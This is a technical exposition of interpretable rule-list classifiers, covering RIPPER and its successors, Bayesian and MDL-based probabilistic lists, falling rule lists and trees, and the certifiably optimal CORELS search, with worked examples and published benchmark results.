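RIPPER learns each rule from the examples that earlier rules left behind, so a rule may be less accurate on its own than it was during learning. Suppose rule 1 for some class matches 50 positives and 10 negatives, and RIPPER then removes all 60 examples. Rule 2 matches 20 positives and one negative, a precision of 95% on the remaining data. If it would also have matched the 10 negatives that rule 1 removed, its precision on the whole dataset is 20 out of 31, or 65%. The list's predictions are the same either way, since rule 1 already misclassifies those 10 cases.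 But a doctor who used rule 2 alone would be relying on a much weaker rule than the training figures suggested.

Keeping the classes in blocks can also make a list longer. RIPPER can't produce the ten-line list for "at least three of six symptoms", because that list switches back and forth between urgent and routine. To express the pattern exactly, it would need 15 rules above the default if routine is the rarer class, or 20 if urgent is.

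### Cohen's experiments

Cohen tested the algorithms on 37 classification problems, including medical diagnosis, text categorization, DNA sequences and equipment failure prediction. The training sets ranged from 57 to 5,000 examples. He mainly compared the algorithms with C4.5rules, a well-established program by Ross Quinlan that learns a decision tree, turns its paths into rules and then simplifies them.

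The table compares each algorithm with C4.5rules. A win means the algorithm had a lower error rate. The error ratio is the algorithm's error rate divided by that of C4.5rules, averaged over the problems, so a ratio below 1 favours the algorithm.

| Algorithm | Won-lost-tied | Error ratio, all problems | Error ratio without the mushroom data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IREP | 11-23-3 | 1.51 | 1.13 |
| IREP2 | 11-25-1 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
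| IREP\* | 16-21-0 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| RIPPER | 20-15-2 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| RIPPER2 | 21-15-1 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The last column is there because one dataset, on whether mushrooms are edible, distorts the averages. C4.5rules had an error rate of 0.2% on it and IREP had 3.1%, so the ratio between them was very large even though both rates were low.

IREP did badly: without the mushroom data, its error ratio was 1.13, hardly better than the 1.17 Cohen got by running FOIL with no pruning. Each of his changes helped. IREP\* beat IREP on 28 problems and lost on 8, and RIPPER beat IREP\* on 28 and lost on 7. IREP2 and IREP\* rank rules the same way during pruning, so the gap between them in the table probably comes mostly from the use of description length.

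RIPPER2 and C4.5rules were about equally accurate. The difference was not statistically significant, and the average gap in error rate was 0.1 percentage points. RIPPER2 did relatively better with more data. The ratio of its error rate to that of C4.5rules was 1.05 on problems with at most 150 examples and 0.94 on larger ones.

Cohen also found that more data didn't always help IREP. He tested it on a standard chess problem, recognizing illegal positions in an endgame with a king and rook against a king. With no noise in the data, IREP had an error rate of 0.6% whether it learned from 100 examples or 100,000. C4.5rules learned a perfect set of rules from 5,000 examples.

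An artificial example shows how this happens. The answer is yes if a and b hold, or a and c, or a, d and e. IREP's error rate on this pattern stayed at 9.5% whether it had 100 examples or 100,000. Of the 32 combinations of the five features, 13 are positive. IREP adds the condition a first because it has the highest gain, then adds b, which gives a rule that matches eight combinations, all positive. It then tests pruning the rule back to a alone, which matches 13 positives and three negatives. Its pruning score depends on p − n, and 13 − 3 is more than 8 − 0, so it deletes b. The rule "if a, then yes" covers every positive, so learning ends with three of the 32 combinations wrong, which is 9.4%. More examples don't change this result. On Cohen's score, "a and b" gets 1 and "a" gets 0.63, so b stays. IREP\* solved both this problem and the chess one.

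The largest difference was in speed. Cohen generated data from another artificial pattern, with 12 irrelevant features and 20% noise. On 500,000 examples, IREP took about seven minutes of processor time and RIPPER2 took 61. Cohen didn't run C4.5rules on a dataset that large, but he extrapolated from smaller ones and estimated that it would take 79 years. The running time of C4.5rules grew as the cube of the number of examples, while RIPPER2's grew almost in proportion to that number.

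C4.5rules was slow because of how it simplifies rules. C4.5 could build the tree itself from the same data in under seven minutes. On noisy data, the unpruned tree produces a number of rules proportional to the number of examples, and C4.5rules has to remove most of them one at a time. RIPPER starts with a rule set of about the right size and makes a few changes to it.

### Where the method goes wrong

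Greedy growth can miss conditions that are useful only in combination. Suppose a patient is urgent if exactly one of two test results is abnormal, and all four combinations of results are equally common. Half of all patients are then urgent, and a condition on either test alone leaves that proportion unchanged, so its gain is zero. RIPPER will choose an irrelevant feature instead if that feature happens to have a slightly positive gain in the sample. Pruning can't fix a bad first condition either, because RIPPER can delete it only by deleting every condition after it.

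Frank and Witten, in *Generating Accurate Rule Sets Without Global Optimization* (1998), described another failure, which they called hasty generalization. In their example, the best answer has three rules: yes if a; else yes if b; else no. The pruning set looks like this:

| Rule | Positives matched | Negatives matched |
|---|---|---|
| If a, then yes | 30 | 5 |
| Else if b, then yes | 66 | 6 |
| Else no | 0 | 3 |

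The learner has so far found only the first rule, and it tests whether to delete that rule's one condition. The rule is wrong on 5 of its 35 matches, or 14%. A rule with no conditions, which predicts yes for everyone, is wrong on 14 of 110, or 13%. The learner therefore deletes the condition and stops with a single rule that makes 14 errors, although the three rules together would have made 11. It generalized before finding that the cases without *a* needed to be divided further.

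RIPPER wouldn't make exactly this mistake, because it would start with the rarer class, here "no". But the same counts could arise among the cases that match the first condition of a longer rule, and Cohen's score would then also favour deleting too much.

Frank and Witten proposed an alternative, PART, which builds part of a decision tree for each rule, turns the leaf that covers the most examples into a rule, and discards the rest. They compared it with RIPPER on 34 datasets. PART was significantly more accurate on 14 and significantly less accurate on 6, but it did not average fewer rules than RIPPER on any dataset. They also disputed Cohen's finding that RIPPER was as accurate as C4.5's rules, because C4.5 was significantly better on 10 datasets in their tests and significantly worse on 4.

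The number of classes seems to account for much of the difference. On the 12 datasets with four or more classes, PART was significantly better on nine and RIPPER on none. On the 22 datasets with two or three classes, PART was better on five and RIPPER on six. The largest gap was on a vowel-recognition problem with 11 classes, where PART was right 78% of the time and RIPPER 70%. The way RIPPER handles classes may explain this. It has to learn rules for the rarest classes from very few examples, and a case wrongly covered by the rules for an early class never reaches the rules for later ones. Frank and Witten didn't test this explanation.

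The random split can also cause problems, especially in small datasets. If a rare but important group of cases is missing from the pruning set, no example in that set supports the condition that identifies them. Fürnkranz saw this happen with a related method that also reserved a third of the data for pruning. In one run on 250 chess positions, the method found rules that were 98.4% accurate, but then deleted a condition that had no support in the pruning set, and accuracy fell to 81.3%.

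The random split also means that the same data can produce different rules. Cohen averaged over repeated runs in his experiments, but someone who wants a list to read and use has to choose a single one. A different split might have given a list with other conditions and about the same accuracy, so a condition's presence in a RIPPER list is fairly weak evidence that the feature it tests is important.

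### JRip

Many people who use RIPPER today run JRip, the version in Weka, a free collection of machine-learning programs. JRip revises the rules twice by default, so it corresponds to RIPPER2. Its random seed defaults to 1, which makes runs repeatable, but the result still depends just as much on the split.

JRip differs from Cohen's program in a few ways. According to Weka, the original seemed to contain two bugs that slightly affected the size and accuracy of the rule sets, and JRip avoids them. Cohen also didn't define how to order equally common classes, so the two programs may handle them in a different order. This makes a small difference on datasets with many rare classes, such as one on hearing disorders with 24 classes. Users can also switch off the 50% error test, which JRip applies by default alongside the 64-bit rule.

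For pruning, JRip replaces Cohen's score with (p + 1)/(p + n + 2). Weka's stated reason is that a rule that matches nothing in the pruning set then scores 0.5, whereas Cohen's formula would divide by zero. The change also reduces the problem with tiny rules. A rule that matches one positive and no negatives scores 0.67, well below the 0.998 for a rule that matches 1,000 positives and one negative. Weka's developers found JRip quite comparable to the original in accuracy, size and running time.

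### Boosted rules in place of a list

Cohen and Singer's *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner* (1999) later presented SLIPPER, which combines rules differently. It grows and prunes single rules much as RIPPER does, but it doesn't remove the examples that a rule matches. Instead it uses boosting, which gives every example a weight and changes the weights after each rule, so that the examples earlier rules got wrong count more when the next rule is learned.

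Each rule in SLIPPER has a confidence, which is approximately

C = ½ ln(W₊/W₋),

where W₊ is the total weight of the positives that the rule matches and W₋ is the total weight of the negatives. (A small correction prevents division by zero.) Suppose all the weights add up to 1, and a rule matches positives with a total weight of 0.20 and negatives with a total weight of 0.05. Its confidence is ½ ln 4, or about 0.69. SLIPPER then divides the weight of each matched positive by e^0.69, which is 2, and multiplies the weight of each matched negative by 2. Both totals are now 0.10, so the same rule would be no better than chance in the next round. Finally, SLIPPER rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

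SLIPPER chooses conditions using √W₊ − √W₋ instead of FOIL's gain. This formula comes from the analysis of boosting. SLIPPER also needs no description length or revision step. It decides how many rounds to run, up to 100 in the experiments, by testing different numbers on held-out parts of the training data.

To classify a case, SLIPPER adds up the confidences of all the rules that match it and predicts "yes" if the sum is above zero. Every rule has a positive confidence except the default rule, which matches every case and has a negative one.

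Cohen and Singer compared the two programs on 32 two-class problems. SLIPPER had the lower error rate on 20, RIPPER on nine, and they tied on three. On average, SLIPPER's error rate was about 4% lower in relative terms, so if RIPPER was wrong on 20% of cases, SLIPPER would typically be wrong on a little over 19%. The gain was modest, and SLIPPER's models were about three times as long, averaging 17.8 rules to RIPPER's 6.0. SLIPPER was also much slower, taking one to two hours on datasets of 100,000 examples, although its running time grew at a similar rate as datasets got larger.

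Summing confidences lets SLIPPER express patterns that are awkward for a list. It could represent "at least three of six symptoms" with one rule per symptom, each with a confidence of 1, and a default of −2.5. Two symptoms give a total of −0.5 and three give +0.5. Cohen and Singer described SLIPPER's models as compact and comprehensible, since only the rules that match a case affect its prediction. However, instead of stopping at the first match, the reader has to find every rule that applies, add up the confidences and compare the total with the default, and often no single rule determines the answer.

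## Lists that give probabilities: Bayesian, minimum-description-length and falling rule lists

Every rule in a RIPPER list ends in a class. The list gives the same answer, "urgent", for a group in which 55% of the patients were urgent and for one in which 99% were. A probabilistic rule list gives a probability instead. The simplest estimate takes the training cases on which a rule fires and works out what share of them were urgent. With invented records of 1,000 patients, the triage list might look like this:

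| Rule | Patients on whom it fires | Urgent | Probability of urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| If chest pain and low blood pressure | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Else if no fever | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Else | 300 | 180 | 60% |

A cutoff of 50% turns this back into the original list. But the probabilities, like the classes, depend on the order of the rules. The 5% is the share of urgent cases among patients who had no fever and did not have both chest pain and low blood pressure. Suppose 60 of the 100 patients in the first row also had no fever, and 48 of those 60 were urgent. Then 78 of the 660 patients without fever were urgent, or 12%. If the no-fever rule moved to the top of the list, its probability would rise from 5% to 12%, although its condition and the patients would be the same.

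Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, give a list learned from the passenger records of the Titanic. Adult men had a 21% chance of survival; else third-class passengers had 44%; else first-class passengers had 96%; else 88%. When the list predicts that a third-class passenger died, they explain this by the passenger's class alone. That leaves out part of the reason, because the 44% applies only to women and children in third class, and a man in third class would get 21%.

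### Bayesian Rule Lists

Letham and colleagues developed Bayesian Rule Lists, a method that compares whole lists, whereas RIPPER builds a list greedily, one condition at a time. The method estimates how probable each list is given the data. By Bayes' rule, this probability is proportional to the list's prior probability (how plausible it was before seeing the data) times its likelihood (how well it accounts for the recorded outcomes).

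The number of possible lists is enormous, so the method first collects a pool of candidate antecedents, and the lists can use only those. A standard data-mining program builds the pool by finding every conjunction that has few enough conditions and holds for enough training cases.

The prior favours short lists with short rules. The user chooses two numbers, λ for the expected number of rules and η for the expected number of conditions per rule. The prior probability that a list has m rules is proportional to λᵐ/m!, and the prior probability that a rule has c conditions is proportional to ηᶜ/c!. These are Poisson distributions, cut off at the sizes the pool allows. All unused antecedents of the same size are equally likely.

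For example, suppose λ is 3, η is 1, rules have one or two conditions, and the pool has 2,000 unused two-condition antecedents. Adding one of them to a three-rule list multiplies the prior by 3/4 for the extra rule, by 1/3 for having two conditions, and by 1/2,000 for the choice of antecedent. The longer list starts out 8,000 times less probable, and the new rule has to make up for that by fitting the data better.

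The likelihood measures the fit. With two classes, a rule that fires on a positive and b negative cases contributes

a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

and the likelihood of the list is the product over all its rules, including the default. (The general version, for any number of classes, is the Dirichlet-multinomial distribution.) The formula rewards rules whose cases mostly belong to one class. Suppose the default rule covers ten patients, five of them urgent. It contributes 1/2,772. If a new rule picks out exactly the five urgent ones, the two rules contribute 1/6 each, or 1/36 together, which is 77 times as much. That is far short of 8,000, so the shorter list remains more probable. With ten urgent and ten routine patients, a perfect split improves the likelihood about 32,000 times, and the longer list wins.

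The same calculation gives the printed probability, (a + 1)/(a + b + 2), which is the observed proportion after adding one extra case of each class. A rule that fires on two patients, both urgent, gets 75% instead of 100%, with a 95% credible interval from 29% to 99%. These intervals don't include uncertainty about whether the list itself is right.

There are too many possible lists to score them all, so the method samples them. It starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes moving a rule, adding one from the pool or removing one. It usually accepts a change that makes the list more probable and sometimes accepts one that makes it less probable, so in the long run it visits each list in proportion to its probability. Letham and colleagues ran the sampler three times from different starting points, discarded the first half of each run and checked that the runs agreed.

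The sampling produces thousands of lists. To choose one for the reader, Letham and colleagues calculate the average number of rules and the average number of conditions per rule in the sample, then take the most probable list close to both averages. The most probable list overall may be much shorter than is typical of the sample, because there are many more long lists than short ones and each long list therefore has a smaller share of the prior. Averaging the predictions of all the sampled lists tends to be more accurate, but the result is no longer a readable list.

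### Predicting strokes

Letham and colleagues used the method to look for a replacement for CHADS2, a score that doctors use to estimate the risk of stroke in patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. CHADS2 gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and age 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke, mini-stroke or blood clot. A later version, CHA2DS2-VASc, adds vascular disease, age 65 to 74 and female sex.

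The data came from insurance claims for 11.1 million people on Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. The researchers took all 12,586 patients who had a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation and at least a year of records both before and after it. Of these, 1,786 (14%) had a stroke within a year of the diagnosis. The features were age, sex, and whether each of 4,146 drugs and medical conditions appeared in the patient's earlier records. The researchers set λ to 3 and η to 1, and allowed at most two conditions per rule. Requiring each antecedent to have at least 10% support cut millions of possible pairs to about 2,200 antecedents.

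They split the patients into five parts and learned a list five times, each time testing it on the part they had left out. One of the five lists was:

| Rule | Stroke risk within a year | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| If hemiplegia and age over 60 | 58.9% | 53.8–63.8% |
| Else if cerebrovascular disorder | 47.8% | 44.8–50.7% |
| Else if transient ischaemic attack | 23.8% | 19.5–28.4% |
| Else if blocked or narrowed carotid artery without infarction | 15.8% | 12.2–19.6% |
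| Else if altered state of consciousness and age over 60 | 16.0% | 12.2–20.2% |
| Else if age at most 70 | 4.6% | 3.9–5.4% |
| Else | 8.7% | 7.9–9.6% |

Hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body, often after a severe stroke. A cerebrovascular disorder in the records indicates an earlier stroke, and a transient ischaemic attack is a mini-stroke. The top half of the list therefore sorts patients by how serious their earlier strokes were. All five lists had seven lines, including the default, and their antecedents overlapped considerably. The prior mean was only three rules above the default, but the data were strong enough to raise the number to six.

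The main measure of accuracy was the AUC (area under the ROC curve). It is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who had a stroke than for a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Average over all sampled rule lists | 0.775 |
| Random forest (500 decision trees) | 0.774 |
| Logistic regression | 0.767 |
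| Single rule list | 0.756 |
| Support vector machine | 0.753 |
| CHADS2 | 0.721 |
| Decision trees (CART and C5.0) | 0.704 |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | 0.677 |

The single list clearly beat both clinical scores and the decision trees, and it came within 0.02 of the random forest. It did less well in a separate test on men, where it scored 0.738 and CHADS2 scored 0.730. That gap is much smaller than the variation between test parts.

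The comparison favours the rule list because it learned from other patients in the same claims database. CHADS2 has fixed weights, and its developers matched its scores to stroke risks using 1,733 patients on Medicare, the US programme mainly for older people. Some of the list's lead over CHADS2 could disappear in another health system. Letham and colleagues call the list as interpretable as CHADS2, but they based this on its size and did not test it with doctors.

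This list is as easy to misread as the triage list. The rule "Age at most 70: 4.6%" applies only to patients with none of the problems listed above it, so a 65-year-old with hemiplegia has a listed risk of 58.9%, not 4.6%.

In *Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists* (2017), Yang, Rudin and Seltzer sped up the search through possible lists. The faster method still works best with a pool of only about 300 candidate antecedents, and it handles only two classes.

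### Choosing a list by description length

A user of Bayesian Rule Lists has to choose λ and η, and the choice can affect the results. Letham and colleagues tested their method on finished games of tic-tac-toe, where the task is to say whether X has won, which can happen in eight ways, each with three squares in a row. With λ at 8 and η at 3, which match the correct answer, the method found all eight ways and made no mistakes, while the decision trees were right 90% to 94% of the time. Proença and van Leeuwen (2019), in *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, ran the scalable version on the same data with λ starting at 5 and η at 1. It produced about six rules and had an AUC of 0.86.

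Proença and van Leeuwen wanted a method that needs no such settings and handles any number of classes. They used description length, which RIPPER uses to decide when to stop adding rules and which rules to keep. Here it scores the entire list:

total bits = bits to write down the rules + bits to write down the classes of the training cases, given the rules.

The best list has the smallest total. Each rule has its own code for the classes, which starts by treating all classes as equally likely and updates after every case. If nearly all of a rule's cases belong to one class, each case soon takes very few bits. For the setting that Letham and colleagues used, the number of bits for the classes equals minus the base-2 logarithm of the Bayesian likelihood, so a 77-fold improvement in likelihood saves 6.3 bits.

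The two methods penalize rules differently. Proença and van Leeuwen use a standard code for whole numbers in which larger numbers take slightly more bits, and add log₂ of the number of features for each condition. With 35 features, a rule with one condition takes about 6.6 bits and a rule with two takes about 12.8. The user doesn't have to guess the length of the list beforehand.

Their algorithm, CLASSY, found this list for a small dataset of 101 animals in seven classes:

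1. If no backbone, then invertebrate 55%, bug 45%.
2. Else if it does not breathe, then fish 93%, reptile 7%.
3. Else if feathers, then bird 100%.
4. Else if no milk, then reptile 50%, amphibian 50%.
5. Else mammal 100%.

The four rules take 31 bits to encode, and the classes of the 101 animals take another 110 with them, for a total of 141. Without the rules, the classes would take about 255 bits. The list classified 87% of test cases correctly. Its probabilities show that rule 4 cannot distinguish reptiles from amphibians, which a list that gave only classes would hide.

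Unlike RIPPER, CLASSY doesn't need to take the classes in order, because each rule gives a probability for every class. It searches greedily, at each step adding the candidate rule that saves the most bits per case covered and removing the cases that rule covers, until no candidate saves any bits. Dividing by the number of cases stops it from choosing broad but mediocre rules early, much as Cohen's pruning score did for RIPPER. The divided saving gave a higher AUC than the undivided saving on 15 of 17 datasets.

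Proença and van Leeuwen compared CLASSY with other methods on those 17 datasets, nine with two classes and eight with more. For every dataset, CLASSY's candidate antecedents had at most four conditions and at least 5% support, which gave pools of 144 to more than 330,000 antecedents. For RIPPER they used JRip with two rounds of revision. The table shows six of the datasets with more than two classes.

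| Dataset | Classes | AUC, CLASSY | AUC, JRip | Conditions, CLASSY | Conditions, JRip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 3 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 65 | 108 |
| Heart disease | 5 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 4 | 6 |
| Page blocks | 5 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 13 | 9 |
| LED digits | 10 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 46 | 74 |
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 221 | 439 |
| Chess endgames | 18 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 483 | 2,688 |

On the eight datasets with more than two classes, CLASSY had the higher AUC on seven and tied on one, a statistically significant difference. On the nine with two classes, it won five, lost three and tied one. Accuracy, the share of cases classified correctly, did not differ significantly in either group. AUC depends on how well a model's probabilities rank cases, so one would expect CLASSY to do well on it.

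CLASSY also ran about ten times faster than Scalable Bayesian Rule Lists while considering around 100 times as many candidates, though it was slower than JRip. The results suggest that description length can replace tuning without much loss. But not every resulting list is readable. The chess list has 195 rules, too many for anyone to take in at once.

### Falling rule lists

In the stroke list, the risk drops to 4.6% on the sixth line and rises to 8.7% on the seventh. If a nurse looking for the patients at highest risk stopped reading when the risks became small, she or he would miss the higher-risk group at the bottom.

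Wang and Rudin (2014), in *Falling Rule Lists*, required the probability to decrease, or at least never increase, from each rule to the next. The triage list breaks this requirement, since its probabilities are 80%, 5% and 60%. It can be rewritten with the same three groups of patients:

1. If chest pain and low blood pressure, then 80%.
2. Else if fever, then 60%.
3. Else 5%.

Falling rule lists were designed with medical decisions in mind. Doctors already check for the most dangerous conditions first, and with a falling list they can read as many rules as they need. If a hospital's follow-up programme has room for only the riskiest patients, the first few rules describe them.

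The constraint also changes what a rule means when read alone. A patient who matches a rule gets their risk estimate from that rule or an earlier one, and every earlier rule has a risk at least as high. If the rule for fever gives a risk of 60%, the list therefore gives anyone with a fever a risk of at least 60%. A rule read alone from an ordinary probabilistic list has no such guarantee.

Wang and Rudin adapted the Bayesian approach to learn these lists. They work with odds, the probability of the outcome divided by the probability of its absence. They start with the odds for the default rule and multiply them by a factor of at least 1 at each step up the list, so the probability never rises from one rule to the next in any list the search considers. In the triage example, the odds are about 0.053 for the default, 1.5 for fever (28.5 times as high) and 4 for the first rule (2.7 times as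 high again). The search makes random changes, as in Bayesian Rule Lists, to find a single highly probable list.

Their main test used records from a large US hospital on 7,944 patients with no history of multiple readmissions. The aim was to predict who would return within 30 days of leaving. The list learned from the full data was:

| Rule | Risk of readmission | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| If bed sores and missed appointments | 33.25% | 770 |
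| Else if poor prognosis and needs maximum care | 28.42% | 278 |
| Else if poor condition and missed appointments | 24.63% | 337 |
| Else if bed sores | 19.81% | 308 |
| Else if suicidal or violent thoughts and missed appointments | 18.21% | 291 |
| Else if needs maximum care | 13.84% | 477 |
| Else if missed appointments | 6.00% | 1,127 |
| Else if mood problems | 4.45% | 1,325 |
| Else | 0.88% | 3,031 |

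The first three rules cover 17% of the patients and, by the table's figures, about 56% of the readmissions. That is a useful result from five of more than 30 features.

Readers still need to be careful with the numbers further down the list. The seventh rule gives a risk of 6% for patients who had missed appointments, but many others who had missed appointments fall under rules 1, 3 and 5, where the risks are much higher. Adding up the counts shows that at least 14% of all patients who had missed appointments came back. So 6% is a correct minimum for the risk among all these patients, but a poor estimate of it.

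### What the constraint costs

On the readmission data, falling rule lists had an average AUC of 0.80, against 0.82 for logistic regression and 0.79 for a random forest. On four public datasets they did somewhat worse than the best unconstrained method: 0.91 against 0.97 for detecting spam, 0.82 against 0.85 for breast masses on mammograms, 0.95 against 0.99 for another breast cancer dataset, and 0.89 against 0.94 for rating cars. Wang and Rudin expected to lose some accuracy, and argued that an interpretable model in use is better than a more accurate one that goes unused.

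Chen and Rudin (2017), in *An Optimization Approach to Learning Falling Rule Lists*, give an example in which the constraint rules out every useful list. Of 19 training cases, 14 are positive. Each candidate antecedent matches 8 positives and 3 negatives (73% positive), which leaves 6 positives and 2 negatives for the default (75% positive). No candidate can come first because 75% is higher than 73%, so the only falling list is the default rule by itself. Yet a difference of two percentage points in 19 cases is almost certainly due to chance.

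Their solution is a "softly falling" list. The search may use a rule that breaks the order, but it is penalized in proportion to the increase in probability. Afterwards, the method lowers any probability that is higher than an earlier one. This is harmless in the example, where the default would drop from 75% to 73%, but would be serious in the stroke list, where the default risk would drop from 8.7% to 4.6%. A large enough penalty should steer the search away from lists that need such large corrections, but a reader of a softly falling list can't tell from the printed numbers which ones the method has lowered.

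Chen and Rudin also replaced the Bayesian score with a simpler one, the weighted total of the list's mistakes plus a small penalty for each rule. The user sets the weight w, which is how many times worse a missed positive is than a false alarm. They proved that in the best list, every rule above the default has a probability greater than 1/(1 + w). If a missed positive is seven times as bad, the limit is 12.5%. Everyone at lower risk goes to the default, so the list separates only the high-risk groups from each other.

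They tested this on 45,211 calls by a bank that was selling savings deposits, of which 5,289 succeeded. The top rule of one list picked out customers who had said yes in an earlier campaign and had no credit in default, and 65% of them subscribed. The probabilities fell through five more rules to 7% for customers who matched no rule. That last group was so large that it contained 45% of all the subscribers. The falling lists were close in accuracy to decision trees, random forests and boosted trees across a range of weights. The search was also faster than the Bayesian one, because it calculated the best score that any list with a given prefix could reach, and abandoned the prefix if that was worse than the best list so far. It doesn't prove that its final list is the best, whereas the method in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) does so for lists without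 the falling constraint.

### Falling trees

Babbar, Boner and colleagues, including Rudin, list several faults in these methods in *Falling Trees* (2026). A single path of rules is very restrictive. Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best list, and both depend on a pool of antecedents mined beforehand, which is usually too large to search completely. Each run produces only one model, so a doctor who objects to a rule has to wait for another run.

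They propose a decision tree with a similar constraint. At any test where one answer leads to a final prediction and the other leads to more tests, the final prediction must have a risk at least as high as everything below the other answer. The algorithm, GRAVITree, minimizes

error rate + μ × number of branching tests,

where a branching test is one whose two answers both lead to further tests. It also limits the depth of the tree and the smallest size of a final group. A tree with no branching tests is a rule list with one condition per rule. With μ at 0.01, an extra branch has to correct more than 1% of the training cases to be worthwhile, and with μ at 1 it never is, so every result is a falling rule list. The algorithm returns all the trees whose score is close to the best, known as the Rashomon set.

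A tree can build conjunctions by branching, whereas the falling triage list needs "chest pain and low blood pressure" as a single antecedent. The tree can test for chest pain first, then test the patients who have it for low blood pressure. Patients with both get the 80% prediction, and everyone else goes on to a test for fever. This takes one branching test and no pool of antecedents.

Babbar and colleagues compared the two settings of μ on 21 datasets. They counted the average number of tests that a model needs to classify a positive case, which measures how quickly a user can identify someone at high risk. They ran ordinary sparse trees, which have a penalty on the number of final groups and no falling constraint, on these datasets and one more. The averages across datasets work out as follows:

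| Comparison | Model | Error on test data | Tests per positive case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 datasets | Falling trees | 23% | 2.9 |
| 21 datasets | Falling rule lists | 29% | 2.0 |
| 22 datasets | Falling trees | 23% | 2.9 |
| 22 datasets | Ordinary sparse trees | 23% | 3.2 |

Falling trees had a lower error than falling lists on 18 of the 21 datasets. The largest gains were on data such as the car ratings, where the error fell from 38% to 14%. But the trees needed more tests per positive case than the lists on 20 of the 21. They needed fewer than ordinary trees on 16 of 22 datasets, and the average saving was about a third of a test. Someone who cares mainly about reaching high-risk cases quickly may still prefer the list.

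A low number of tests can be misleading, though. On one artificial dataset, the falling lists needed only 0.47 tests per positive case but missed 94% of the positives. Many of those lists were little more than a default prediction.

The lists in this comparison had only one condition per rule, so they were weaker than those of Wang and Rudin or Chen and Rudin. Babbar and colleagues also extended Chen and Rudin's random search to collect many lists with up to two conditions per rule. These lists had an average error of about 30% on the same 21 datasets, so allowing a second condition did not close the gap on its own. The search is approximate and optimizes a slightly different score, so better two-condition lists may exist.

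In a case study on deaths in intensive care, the best tree with no branching was right on 66% of test patients. Trees with one, two and three branching tests scored 69%, 71% and 69%. XGBoost, a method that combines many trees, reached 73% on the same yes-or-no features and 78% with the original measurements.

The probabilities in these trees overstate the patients' actual risks of dying. Only 3,148 of the 30,238 patients died, so a model could be right 90% of the time by predicting survival for everyone. To avoid this, Babbar and colleagues discarded survivors at random until half of the remaining patients were ones who had died. The order of the groups is still meaningful, but a printed risk of 50% corresponds to about 10% among the original patients, and 80% to about 32%.

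## Searching for the best list, and how many lists are nearly as good

RIPPER, Bayesian Rule Lists and CLASSY often find good lists, but none of them shows how much better the best possible list would be. Elaine Angelino and colleagues, including Rudin, built CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), which finds a list and proves that no other list scores better. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* explains that this proof helps a user decide whether a more complicated model is necessary. A poor list from a greedy search may only mean that the search missed a better one.

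### The score and the central bound

CORELS gives each list a score, and lower is better:

score = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules above the default.

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it corrects more than 1% of the training cases. CORELS takes its antecedents from a pool of candidates collected beforehand, as Bayesian Rule Lists does. It doesn't have to search over predictions, because the best prediction for each rule is the most common class among the cases on which the rule fires.

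The search starts with an empty prefix and adds one antecedent at a time, forming a tree in which each prefix extends its parent by one rule. This saves work because the program can reuse the parent's error count and check the new rule only on the cases that the parent's rules don't cover. But with 122 candidate antecedents, the tree has about 25 billion prefixes of five rules.

To avoid checking them all, CORELS calculates a lower bound for each prefix:

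bound = share of all cases that the prefix itself misclassifies + λ × number of rules in the prefix.

Later rules can't change how earlier rules classified a case. Any list that extends a prefix therefore keeps all the prefix's rules and errors, so its score can't be lower than the prefix's bound.

Suppose there are 1,000 training cases, λ is 0.01 and the best score so far is 0.30. A three-rule prefix that misclassifies 280 cases has a bound of 0.28 + 0.03 = 0.31. CORELS discards it and all its extensions, because they would score at least 0.31 even if they classified every remaining case correctly. A three-rule prefix that misclassifies 240 cases has a bound of 0.27, so CORELS keeps it. Since each further rule adds 0.01, only extensions that add one or two rules could score below 0.30.

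A prefix with 265 errors falls in between. Its bound is 0.295, so the prefix followed by a default rule beats 0.30 if the default makes fewer than five errors. Any longer list that starts with this prefix would score at least 0.305, so CORELS checks this one list and doesn't extend the prefix.

### Three more bounds

Under the minimum-support bound, each rule in the best list must correctly classify at least a share λ of the training cases, which is 10 cases in this example. If a rule gets only 8 right, deleting it adds at most 0.008 to the error but lowers the penalty by 0.010, so a list containing it can't be the best. An antecedent that matches fewer than 10 cases therefore can't appear in the best list and can be safely left out of the pool.

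The equivalent-points bound uses cases that no rule can separate. Suppose that 50 of the patients not covered by the prefix with 240 errors match exactly the same candidate antecedents, and that 25 of them are urgent and 25 routine. Every list gives all 50 the same prediction, so it gets 25 of them wrong. This raises the bound from 0.27 to 0.295, and CORELS no longer needs to extend the prefix.

The permutation bound applies to prefixes that contain the same antecedents in different orders. These prefixes may make different numbers of errors, but they leave the same cases for later rules, so any continuation adds the same number of errors to each. CORELS therefore keeps only the order with the lowest bound, out of six possible orders for three antecedents and about 3.6 million for ten.

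Angelino and colleagues measured how much each bound helped by running the search without it. On records of criminal defendants, the search took about a minute on average with all the bounds, and eight times as long without the permutation bound. Without the equivalent-points bound, it ran out of memory after more than two hours, and in three of the ten runs it had not yet found the best list. On records of police stops, the permutation bound mattered most, and removing it made the search at least 68 times slower. In a typical run on the defendant records, CORELS checked 28 million prefixes in 36 seconds. The researchers estimated that checking every prefix of up to ten rules would take 21 million years.

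### What the certificate covers

The search ends when no remaining prefix has a bound below the best score found so far. CORELS usually finds the best list long before then and spends most of its time proving that no other list is better. The table gives average times for 29,595 police stops in New York, with 46 candidate antecedents.

| λ | Rules in the best list | Time to find it | Total time, including the proof |
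|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.002 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.008 seconds | 70 seconds |
| 0.0025 | 6–10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes |

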